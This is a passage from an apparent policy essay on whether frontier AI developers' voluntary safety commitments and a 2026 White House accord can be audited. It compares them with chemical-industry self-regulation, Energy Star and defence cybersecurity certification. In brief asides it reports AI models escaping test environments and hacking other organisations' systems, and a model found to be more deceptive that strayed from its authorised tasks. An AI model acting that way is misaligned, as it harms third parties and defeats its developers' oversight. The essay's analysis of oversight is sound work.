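Anthropic went further in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company not to train or release models beyond certain capability levels unless it already had adequate safeguards. In the new version, Anthropic no longer promised to do this alone, and it separated its own plans from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also added regular public risk reports.

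One reason Anthropic gave was that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that governments had been slow to act, that tests of dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results, and that some of the strongest security measures were more than a single company could achieve.

The first reason is strong. In the two-firm example, which is a commercial version of it, the firm that keeps its promise alone ends up worst off. But any developer that considers itself more careful than the others can make the same argument, and most developers probably see themselves that way. If they all act on it, nobody stops. The argument therefore supports a rule that binds everyone better than it supports trusting each company's judgment.

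Both texts show what the companies thought at the time. OpenAI's clause of April 2025 may not describe its present policy, because Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, that the company was about to revise its rules.

### OpenAI stops, twice

The events of August and September 2026 are the best evidence that competition does not always keep AI developers from pausing their work. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that after a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October.

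During that second pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 28 September). The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

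These decisions required money and time in a close race, and no law obliged OpenAI to make them. They contradict the theory that firms always skip safeguards when rivals might gain.

The commitments came at a time when skipping them was unusually risky, though. OpenAI was facing a class-action lawsuit because one of its AI systems had autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack. In company emails, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, had begun investigating OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and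 OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026).

With reporters, regulators and plaintiffs watching, OpenAI had reason to think that somebody would notice another escape and that it would lead to expensive lawsuits and lost customers. That raises p, F and v in the deterrence formula, while the safeguard required a delay of weeks. So the pauses fit the theory quite well, once it includes scrutiny. But they may equally show that OpenAI's leaders were frightened by what their models had done and wanted to fix it. Both explanations predict the same behaviour that autumn. They would predict different behaviour only in a year when no recent accident is in the news and a rival is about to take the lead.

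The two decisions also differ in how easily the public can verify them. Anyone could see that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't come out in October, but the public has only OpenAI's account of what the company paused and for how long. An outsider with access to OpenAI's systems could easily test one claim in that account, that a central control can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

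### The accord

On 29 September 2026, while OpenAI's second pause was still in force, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the accord's title is broader than it sounds.

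Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the two-page document. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
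2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause on hacking followed disclosures by three AI developers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also reported models that reached beyond their test environments.

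The accord's arrangement resembles the way banks divide control among managers, internal checkers and outside auditors. It is more serious than the 2023 promises, which included outside red-teaming but no outside check on whether companies kept their other commitments. Its reporting is narrower, though, because the findings go to a committee of the board, whereas the 2023 signatories promised to report to the public.

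Amazon and Microsoft both signed in July 2023, but neither they nor any Chinese developer is among the six signatories. A signatory that slows down for an audit therefore has strong rivals that have made no such promise.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a set of deadlines agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them. (The list names SpaceX where the accord had xAI. Elon Musk runs both.) They match the four layers roughly as follows:

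| Layer | Deadline | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | What the minimum is, and whether it will be the same at every company |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can delay a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | Who qualifies, what the auditor examines and when the work must end |
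| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | What happens if the company doesn't fix a problem |

The public will be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor by New Year, provided the company names the firm. But a company that promised only to "aim" for a board meeting can miss that deadline without breaking its promise.

### What the auditor would audit

Hiring an auditor is only the beginning of an audit, and the companies have not agreed on what comes next.

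The accord calls for an independent auditor but sets no qualifications. A large accounting firm, a specialist testing group and a newly founded consultancy might all qualify. By contrast, an accountant who audits a company's books needs a licence, follows published auditing standards and checks the books against published accounting rules. No official body accredits auditors of frontier AI in this way, and each AI company will choose and pay its own auditor.

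A second problem is that the companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for safety controls, and those standards are internal. Unless the companies agree on a common standard, each auditor will compare a developer's conduct with rules that the developer wrote, whereas even ISO 9001 auditors start from a published standard. A company with demanding rules could then fail its audit while one with weak rules passed, which would reward weak rules.

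Nobody has said how much access auditors will get, which is a more immediate problem than the large question of what they could establish about a model with full access. An auditor who only reads policies and interviews managers might conclude that the controls are "working" without ever testing a model, and could report having assessed them as truthfully as an auditor who spent months trying to break them.

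The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A developer could hire an auditor on 30 December, release several models over the following year and receive the audit report after the last release.

A bad report carries no automatic penalty, and if it is private, it deters nobody unless customers hear about it. The government announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quoted a comparison with a constitution, but courts usually enforce constitutions.

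The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might supply some of the missing penalty, since it can act against companies that deceive consumers, and knowingly breaking a public promise may count as deception. But the promise would have to be specific enough that a breach would be clear. "We will hire an auditor by 31 December" might be specific enough, but "We will ensure that identified issues are remediated" would be open to much dispute. Duball notes that Trump's list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI included the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

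### For and against the accord

The signatories presented the accord as a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters that it wasn't the only thing they would ever do. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". His claim is truer of safeguards that customers notice than of safeguards against rare disasters. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had called for developers to slow down, was more cautious and said that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion.

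Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to get into easily. His argument has some merit, but it fits poorly with the agreement's third commitment, which is to bring outsiders in.

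The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, gave the accord a more independent welcome. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A voluntary scheme does have advantages while nobody yet knows which controls work best. Six companies trying six approaches may learn more than a legislature would by choosing one too early, and they will also create paid work for auditors.

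Critics doubted that the companies would do anything they found inconvenient. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race could reduce the harm, because the public bears the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. "Only" seems too strong, given that OpenAI shelved a model without any law requiring it. But Pascal is right that the public bears the consequences, and the accord does not change that.

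Liability is already having some effect without new legislation. In its IPO prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that errors or misalignment in autonomous systems could cause real-world harm. A company that has to tell investors about such risks has a financial reason to reduce them. It also has a reason to want a favourable auditor's report to show in court, though not necessarily a thorough audit.

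The threat of federal law is weak. Trump opposes new AI safety rules, Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technology had made earlier congressional proposals obsolete. The threat from the states is more substantial, since Illinois has passed a law that requires audits. The accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

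In the meantime, the six companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they produce a common written standard with stated tests, auditors will have a firmer basis for their checks than each company's own rules. The companies would still be regulating themselves, as chemical manufacturers did in the 1980s.

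## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the best-known study of the industry's response, reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished individual companies from the industry as a whole.

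The main US chemical trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded by adopting a programme called Responsible Care in 1988. Members ratified it in October 1989, and any company that wanted to belong to the association had to take part. Jennifer Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. AI developers were in a similar position when they signed the accord in September 2026.

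### What members promised, and who checked

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, transport, and what happened to chemicals after sale.

The codes specified activities for companies to carry out but set no level of performance. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount. As King and Lenox point out, a company could meet that requirement by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

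Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but when King and Lenox wrote, it had never done so. It relied on embarrassment instead, an approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Chief executives could learn in closed meetings which companies were behind.

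Competition law was part of the reason. It often restricts the penalties that rivals can agree to impose on one another, because a group of firms that can punish a member for polluting could also punish it for cutting prices. The six AI companies that have agreed to write standards together could face the same obstacle if they try to enforce them.

Participants were supposed to make their safety and environmental policies public. As a crude check, campaigners at the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 plants in 1992 with nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% of the plants responded and that 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by industry peers, but these did not look for breaches of the law. When the campaigners repeated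 their check in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox could test the programme because US law had required larger factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987, whether or not they belonged to the programme. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes these reports as the Toxic Release Inventory. King and Lenox used the figures for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical firms. Members made up about 9% of the firms but owned roughly a third of the plants. The other firms served as the comparison group.

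A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. For each chemical, they divided the pounds a plant released by the number of pounds spilled that triggers an emergency report, which is one for arsenic and 5,000 for rubbing alcohol, and then added the results. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol would score 10/1 + 5,000/5,000 = 11. They then compared each plant's score with the score they would expect for a plant with the same number of employees in the same branch of the industry.

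Firms that polluted heavily for their size and branch of the industry were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their branches. In a separate calculation that included the three years before the programme, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2. The industry nearly halved its toxicity-weighted emissions over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that had little to do with membership. Lenox later told a student newspaper that public pressure and more efficient production were the main causes of the improvement (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

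When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it had not sped it up. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier. Or the programme might have worked by drawing public attention to the firms outside it.

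A deeper problem is that firms chose whether to join. A simple comparison of members and non-members would make the programme look worse than it was if firms joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted help, and better if they joined because they were going to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper that they later revised and published in 2013.

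Their solution relies on the fact that a company joins as a whole, while each of its plants pollutes separately. In their example, Dow Chemical comes under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow has to spend that money anyway, so joining Responsible Care now costs it less. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, although the pressure in New Jersey does not directly change that plant's emissions. Pressure on a company's other plants therefore works a little like a lottery, putting some plants in the programme for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. The researchers also used whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

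The final version covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase offset between three and four years of that decline.

The direction of this result deserves more trust than its size. In the working paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction on average and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the calculation, though there they measured air pollution per employee. Before adjustment, members did better on that measure. Their air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6% for non-members. Adjustment is reasonable, because members tended to start out dirtier and dirty plants usually improve faster,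 but the conclusion depends on it. The Dow example has a weakness too. If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving its dirtiest work to Louisiana, the method would wrongly count the extra pollution there as an effect of Responsible Care. If Dow instead took cleaner methods from New Jersey to Louisiana, the programme would get undeserved credit.

None of these calculations shows that members cleaned up faster because they belonged.

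### Free riders with a badge

Both pairs of researchers suspect free riding, because every member benefited from the industry's better reputation, whether or not it had paid for cleaner plants. King and Lenox add that membership could work as a kind of insurance. After an accident, a company could cite Responsible Care as evidence that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. A dirty company has the most use for such evidence, and once it has joined and the pressure eases, it can get away with doing less. Membership also made it harder for outsiders to tell careful companies from careless ones.

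This explanation fits the finding that dirtier firms were more likely to join. However, if free riders were ruining the programme's reputation, one would expect clean firms to leave and more dirty ones to join. King and Lenox looked for this shift and found that the membership stayed much the same.

Some firms, especially small ones, may also fail to keep their promises because they lack the staff or knowledge, as Potoski and Prakash (2013) note in *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes. Such firms need help more than punishment. A lack of staff or knowledge seems a weak explanation for Responsible Care, because its members were mostly larger than the firms outside it.

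King and Lenox also observed that members had joined forces to protect their shared reputation, and that pollution mattered to them mainly when it damaged that reputation. Fishermen who share a lake can save their livelihoods only by leaving enough fish in it, but a trade association can protect its members' reputation either by reducing pollution or by changing what people think about it, and advertising may be cheaper.

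*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership did significantly reduce workplace accidents, although no outsider checked the safety codes either. The study covered 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001, and used a similar method to deal with firms' choice to join. The most likely reason for the reduction is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas much of the harm from toxic emissions falls on the neighbours.

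### The auditors arrive

By 2002 Responsible Care was losing its purpose. Laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by then, up from 13% in 1988, according to a conference draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Companies had begun to distance themselves from the programme. Criticism from researchers may also have helped to change it. Andrew King says that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving the programme (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

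In June 2002 the association approved compulsory third-party certification. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to complete its first certification by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years. Accredited firms audited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants.

The auditors certified a management system. A company could choose the association's own version or one combined with ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management. The company had to show that it set goals, checked its progress, corrected its mistakes and was moving towards better performance. As with ISO 9001, neither version required a particular level of performance, so an auditor could not fail a plant for high emissions alone.

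In the published version of the emissions study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) found that certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect on emissions. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in emissions at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants.

Li and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for accidents in a conference paper covering 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010, and found no significant effect on accidents in general or on fatal ones. They also found no significant safety advantage for members over this later period as a whole, so the earlier advantage had either been limited to the first years or disappeared as other companies caught up.

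Li and colleagues concluded that certification can help where self-regulation is failing, as with pollution, but adds little where it already works, as with accidents. Their conclusion about pollution relied partly on the 2013 draft of the emissions study, which reported a reduction. The published version no longer reported that reduction, so the conclusion about pollution lost its main support.

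This is thin evidence for judging certification. The two studies share two of their three authors, and both cover periods ending in 2010, three years after the first round of certificates was complete. They could have missed a modest benefit. If there was no benefit, the reason could be that the auditors examined management systems instead of emissions, or that the law already required most of what members had promised.

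### Certified programmes elsewhere

ISO 14001 has a better record than Responsible Care, which attracted dirtier companies. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* (Toffel, 2006) used data on thousands of American factories and found that ISO 14001 attracted cleaner companies, which then improved further after adopting it. But Vidovic and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by King and others in which ISO 14001 certification was not associated with lower emissions.

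The difference between Toffel's result and the one for Responsible Care may come from how firms got their certificates. ISO 14001 certification was generally voluntary, so factories that could easily meet the standard had the most reason to apply. Responsible Care imposed audits on companies that had joined when it had none, and a company that wanted only the badge could look for the least demanding way to keep it.

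The widest comparison is *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 103 studies of 23 programmes. Programmes with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve members' environmental and financial performance. This supports the case for strict programmes, but it doesn't separate the effect of outside certification from the effects of everything else a well-run programme does. Strict programmes may also attract firms that are readier to improve, and pooling studies doesn't remove that bias if the original studies didn't correct for it.

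### Why anyone could measure this

King and Lenox acknowledged that they were lucky in their subject, because the United States has elaborate public reporting rules and the chemical industry is among its most closely measured. They wrote that a study like theirs "would be almost impossible" in many other industries.

Researchers could evaluate the programme without the association's permission and without relying on its own claims of success. The law also required non-members to report, which gave researchers a comparison group. Reporting began before the programme did. The factories reported their own figures, which could be wrong, but they all had to report the same chemicals in the same units.

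Most of the important safety properties of AI systems have no such record. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its users, but they have no agreed unit for measuring deception, as they have pounds for measuring arsenic, and no public series of yearly figures covers every developer. If a safety programme for AI developers did no more to improve its members' performance than Responsible Care did in the 1990s, outsiders might be unable to tell.

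Some events would be easier to count, such as a model getting into another organisation's computers without permission. The count would have to include developers outside the programme and start before the programme did. If only the accord's six signatories published figures, and only from 2027, a fall in incidents would look like success even if every other developer had improved just as much.

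## From self-declaration to outside certification: Energy Star and US defence contractors

Few things a government regulates are easier to measure than a refrigerator's electricity use. Any competent laboratory should get nearly the same figure in kilowatt-hours for the same model. Yet from 1992 to 2010 the US government let most manufacturers decide for themselves whether their products qualified for its Energy Star label, which marks appliances that use less energy than similar ones. The government then switched to outside certifiers in about a year.

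The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has tried to make a similar change in how it checks that contractors protect sensitive data. It announced the plan in 2019 and suspended the main part in July 2026. The number of things to check explains less of the difference from Energy Star than one might expect.

### The petrol-powered alarm clock

To get the Energy Star label, a manufacturer signed a partnership agreement with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Department of Energy, tested its product and sent in a form with the results. The product generally had to be 10–25% more efficient than the federal minimum. In most categories, nobody else checked the figures before the product went on sale. The label was valuable because federal agencies generally had to buy labelled products or ones on a similar federal list. Shoppers could also claim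 tax credits or state rebates on some labelled products. By 2009, more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers had qualified.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tried to cheat Energy Star and reported the results in *Energy Star Program* (2010). Its investigators invented four manufacturers, each with a website and a rented mailbox. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 fictitious products. Energy Star accepted 15, rejected two, and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

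One of the accepted products was an alarm clock the size of a small generator that ran on petrol. An automated system had handled the application, and EPA officials said the energy figures were plausible, so probably nobody had read the description. Another was a room air cleaner, pictured on the fake maker's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Energy Star queried the claim that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any similar product on its list, but approved the product after the fake company confirmed the figure by e-mail. Two of the fake companies received purchase enquiries from real businesses.

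Only four of the 20 products needed an outside certificate, and the requirement helped only when somebody confirmed that the certificate existed. It stopped two products. A light bulb failed because no designated laboratory had certified it, and a ventilating fan failed because officials asked the institute that had supposedly tested it and learned that it had not. An air cleaner got through even though the investigators left the space for a UL safety file number blank. When officials asked about the number, the investigators replied by e-mail that the product met the standard, and nobody contacted UL. The investigators never got an answer about the fourth product, a string of lights.

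The test proved that a dishonest company could easily get the label. It did not show how many real companies were dishonest, and the officials argued that other controls caught cheating later. The officials tested some popular models bought after launch, and manufacturers tested one another's products and reported violations. GAO did not examine these controls, but there was some evidence for them. After competitors complained about LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy eventually ordered LG to remove the label from some models.

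Rivals can police one another in this way because anyone can buy a refrigerator and measure its electricity use. AI developers can also test one another's released models, but they can't test a rival's internal security controls.

Energy Star's forms also warned that lying to the government was a crime, but they cited the wrong part of the US legal code, and the partnership agreements left out the warning. Even a correct warning would probably have done little to deter a company that knew nobody was checking its figures.

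### Outside certifiers within a year

The EPA had decided to tighten the programme before GAO published its findings in March 2010. Under its December 2009 plan, the EPA would approve laboratories to test products in most categories before they got the label. In *Third-Party Certification of ENERGY STAR Products*, the EPA officials Vokes and Monahan (2010) told manufacturers that the new rule would cover all products from 1 January 2011.

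Under the new system, a laboratory that the EPA recognises tests the product, and an independent certification body reviews the results before the maker can use the label. EPA's *Conditions and Criteria for Recognition of Certification Bodies* (2015) requires these bodies to check that a recognised laboratory appears on the agency's online list. This check makes it harder to repeat what GAO's investigators did when they submitted the string of lights with results from a made-up accredited laboratory.

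Certification bodies also arrange tests of products that already have the label. Energy Star required tests of at least 10% of the basic models certified, and the Department of Energy ran further tests. A product that fails can lose the label.

The EPA made one large concession to speed and cost. Manufacturers could keep using their own laboratories, even unaccredited ones, if they joined a programme in which a certification body witnessed or supervised the testing, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*. An employee of the manufacturer might therefore still run the test. This is less independent than testing by an outside laboratory, but it made use of existing equipment and skilled staff.

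Electronic Design's *Passing the stress test for energy efficiency* reported some months into 2011 that certification bodies had approved 10,000 new products and that the number of authorised laboratories had risen from about 100 to about 300. This growth supports the Schwartz Reisman Institute group's view that laboratories invest once they can see demand. The figures indicate that the conversion was fast, but they don't measure how much energy it saved or what it cost manufacturers.

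### 110 requirements and a contractor's word

Defence contractors hold a lot of unclassified information that the government still doesn't want foreign spies to read, such as technical details of weapons. This is officially called "controlled unclassified information", or CUI. Since 2017, contractors that handle it have had to follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It has 110 requirements on matters such as training staff, controlling who can log in and monitoring risks.

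A clause in defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires firms to protect this information, so the standard was compulsory for them long before anyone proposed compulsory certificates. For eight years the department mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

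These requirements are harder to check than a refrigerator's energy use. Suppose staff must prove their identity in two ways when they log in. An assessor first has to find out which computers hold the protected information, including any that belong to an outside e-mail provider, and then check whether the firm applies the rule to everyone who uses them or has made exceptions. The firm's compliance may also change within a week of the assessment.

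In 2022 the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation of the standard. Ten firms are a small sample, and the finding doesn't distinguish a firm that misses one of the 110 requirements from one that misses 80. The score that contractors report to the department gives a better idea of how far a firm falls short.

A firm starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it doesn't meet. It loses five points if the gap could let someone break into the network or steal data, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. A firm that met none of the requirements would lose 313 points:

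110 − 313 = −203

The scale therefore runs from 110 down to −203. The weights are useful because they keep a firm from making up for an open network with excellent training records. But the firm scores itself, and the number it submits doesn't show whether it did so honestly.

### MORSECORP's two scores

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and the Air Force, reported a score of 104, six points below the maximum. Missing one serious requirement and one minor one, for example, would lose that many points. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* lists both scores among the facts the company admitted.

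| | Reported in January 2021 | Assessed by July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **Score** | 104 | −142 |
| **Points lost, out of 313** | 6 | 252 |
| **Share of possible deductions** | 2% | 81% |

The consultant found that the company had failed to implement 78% of the required measures, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. That is about 86 of the 110. Reasonable assessors may disagree about whether a firm has fully met a requirement, but such disagreement does not produce a gap of 246 points. Until January 2021, the month it reported a score of 104, MORSECORP did not have a consolidated written security plan for each of its relevant systems, although its contracts required one.

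MORSECORP left the score of 104 in the department's records until June 2023, 11 months after the consultant's warning and three months after receiving a subpoena. The outside assessment produced an accurate figure, but the consultant's client was the company. Nobody had to send the result to the department, the party relying on it.

The government recovered money under the False Claims Act, which makes a firm liable for knowingly submitting false claims for government payment. A bill for contract work can be a false claim if the firm knows it has broken the contract's security terms, even if it hasn't caused a security breach. In March 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million in what Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to correct its own score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

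The Act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. In this case the whistleblower, MORSECORP's former head of security, received $851,000. Insiders can see evidence of an untrue declaration that outsiders can't. In the deterrence formula, the reward raises p, the chance of detection, without requiring the government to inspect anyone.

It probably doesn't raise p by enough. MORSECORP's settlement was the ninth under a cyber-fraud initiative that the Department of Justice announced in 2021, and only the third to focus on NIST SP 800-171, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The two largest settlements were $11 million each. If a contractor saves $300,000 (a made-up figure) by ignoring the standard and would pay $4.6 million if caught, it comes out ahead unless the chance of being caught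 is above 6.5%. Three settlements in less than four years, among tens of thousands of contractors, suggest a much lower chance, though nobody knows how many contractors knowingly misreported their scores.

The Act could also apply to AI developers if a government agency wrote their safety promises into its contracts. It would not apply to a promise on a company's website that was not tied to a government payment.

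### The plan to certify everyone

In 2019, the Defense Department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in response to unreliable self-declarations. Contractors complained about its cost and complexity, and after a nine-month review the department produced a simpler version that cut the number of levels from five to three and let more firms assess themselves, as Defense Daily's *Pentagon Rolls Out Updated 'CMMC 2.0' Aimed At Addressing Complexity, Cost Concerns* reported. The department finalised that version in 2024, after several years of federal rulemaking.

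| Level | Information or work | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic information about federal contracts | Basic security practices | The contractor |
| 2 | CUI | NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor or an approved outside organisation |
| 3 | High-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers | Extra controls from a related standard, NIST SP 800-172 | The government |

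For a Level 2 certificate, an outside assessor examines the contractor's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests some of the security measures. The contractor pays for the assessment, and the certificate generally lasts three years.

A private body, The Cyber AB, accredits the assessment organisations, and a technology association, ISACA, trains and certifies the individual assessors. A 2025 audit by the department's inspector general found that the department had not effectively checked whether assessment organisations met all the conditions before they received authorisation, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026). The audit didn't show that their assessments were wrong, but it gave contractors less reason to trust the organisations they had to pay to assess them.

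The department planned four phases. From 10 November 2025, contractors had to assess themselves to win certain contracts. From 10 November 2026, many of those handling CUI would have needed an outside certificate. The government's Level 3 assessments were to follow in November 2027, and by November 2028 the rules would have covered all relevant contracts. Even on this schedule, the first general requirement for outside certificates would have come seven years after the announcement.

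### Too few assessors

By late 2025 the department had approved 92 assessment organisations, with 633 certified assessors between them. About 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov. If each renewed its certificate every three years, the organisations would have to complete about 26,700 assessments a year, or about 290 each, which is more than one every working day. If each assessment took only one assessor, each assessor would have to complete about 42 a year.

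In its March 2026 report *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity*, GAO warned that the department had no plan for a shortage of assessors. The department could have granted waivers to contractors who couldn't be assessed in time, but CSIS notes that GAO thought relying on waivers would undermine the programme's main purpose.

The number of contractors does not seem to explain the shortage, since Energy Star had qualified more than 40,000 models by 2009, which is not a wholly different scale. Energy Star's laboratories tripled in number within months because the equipment and methods were familiar and manufacturers had been testing their products all along. Under CMMC, people had to learn a new job, pass new examinations and join organisations that the department had to approve. Those organisations also had to invest before they knew when, or whether, contractors would need them.

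### What certification would cost

The department estimated that a small firm's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000. Roughly $31,000 of this would go to the assessors, and the rest would cover the firm's preparation and its staff's time during the assessment. The Small Business Administration, the federal agency that speaks for small firms, estimated that total costs could reach about $594,000.

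The two estimates are so far apart mainly because they cover different costs. The department reasonably left out new software, security staff and repairs to inadequate networks, because contractors had been required to pay for these since 2017. CSIS observes that some critics confuse the cost of an outside assessment with the larger cost of meeting the standard.

If the estimates are roughly right, more than four-fifths of the highest bill would pay for something other than the assessment, and much of that would be security the contractor should already have had. A firm that complains about this part of the bill may be admitting that it hasn't met its contract's requirements. The complaint is still real, because nobody had enforced the duty for eight years, so it had become optional in practice and small firms had set their prices accordingly.

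Some of the other objections are stronger:

- Large contractors often pass Level 2 requirements down to small suppliers whose present work involves no CUI, in case they need to share some later.
- The government marks documents as CUI inconsistently, so firms can't easily tell which of their computers an assessment should cover.
- A firm that wants its first defence contract must pay for security and certification before it can compete, while established contractors may already have suitable networks.
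- Firms with fixed-price contracts can't simply send the government a bill for certification.

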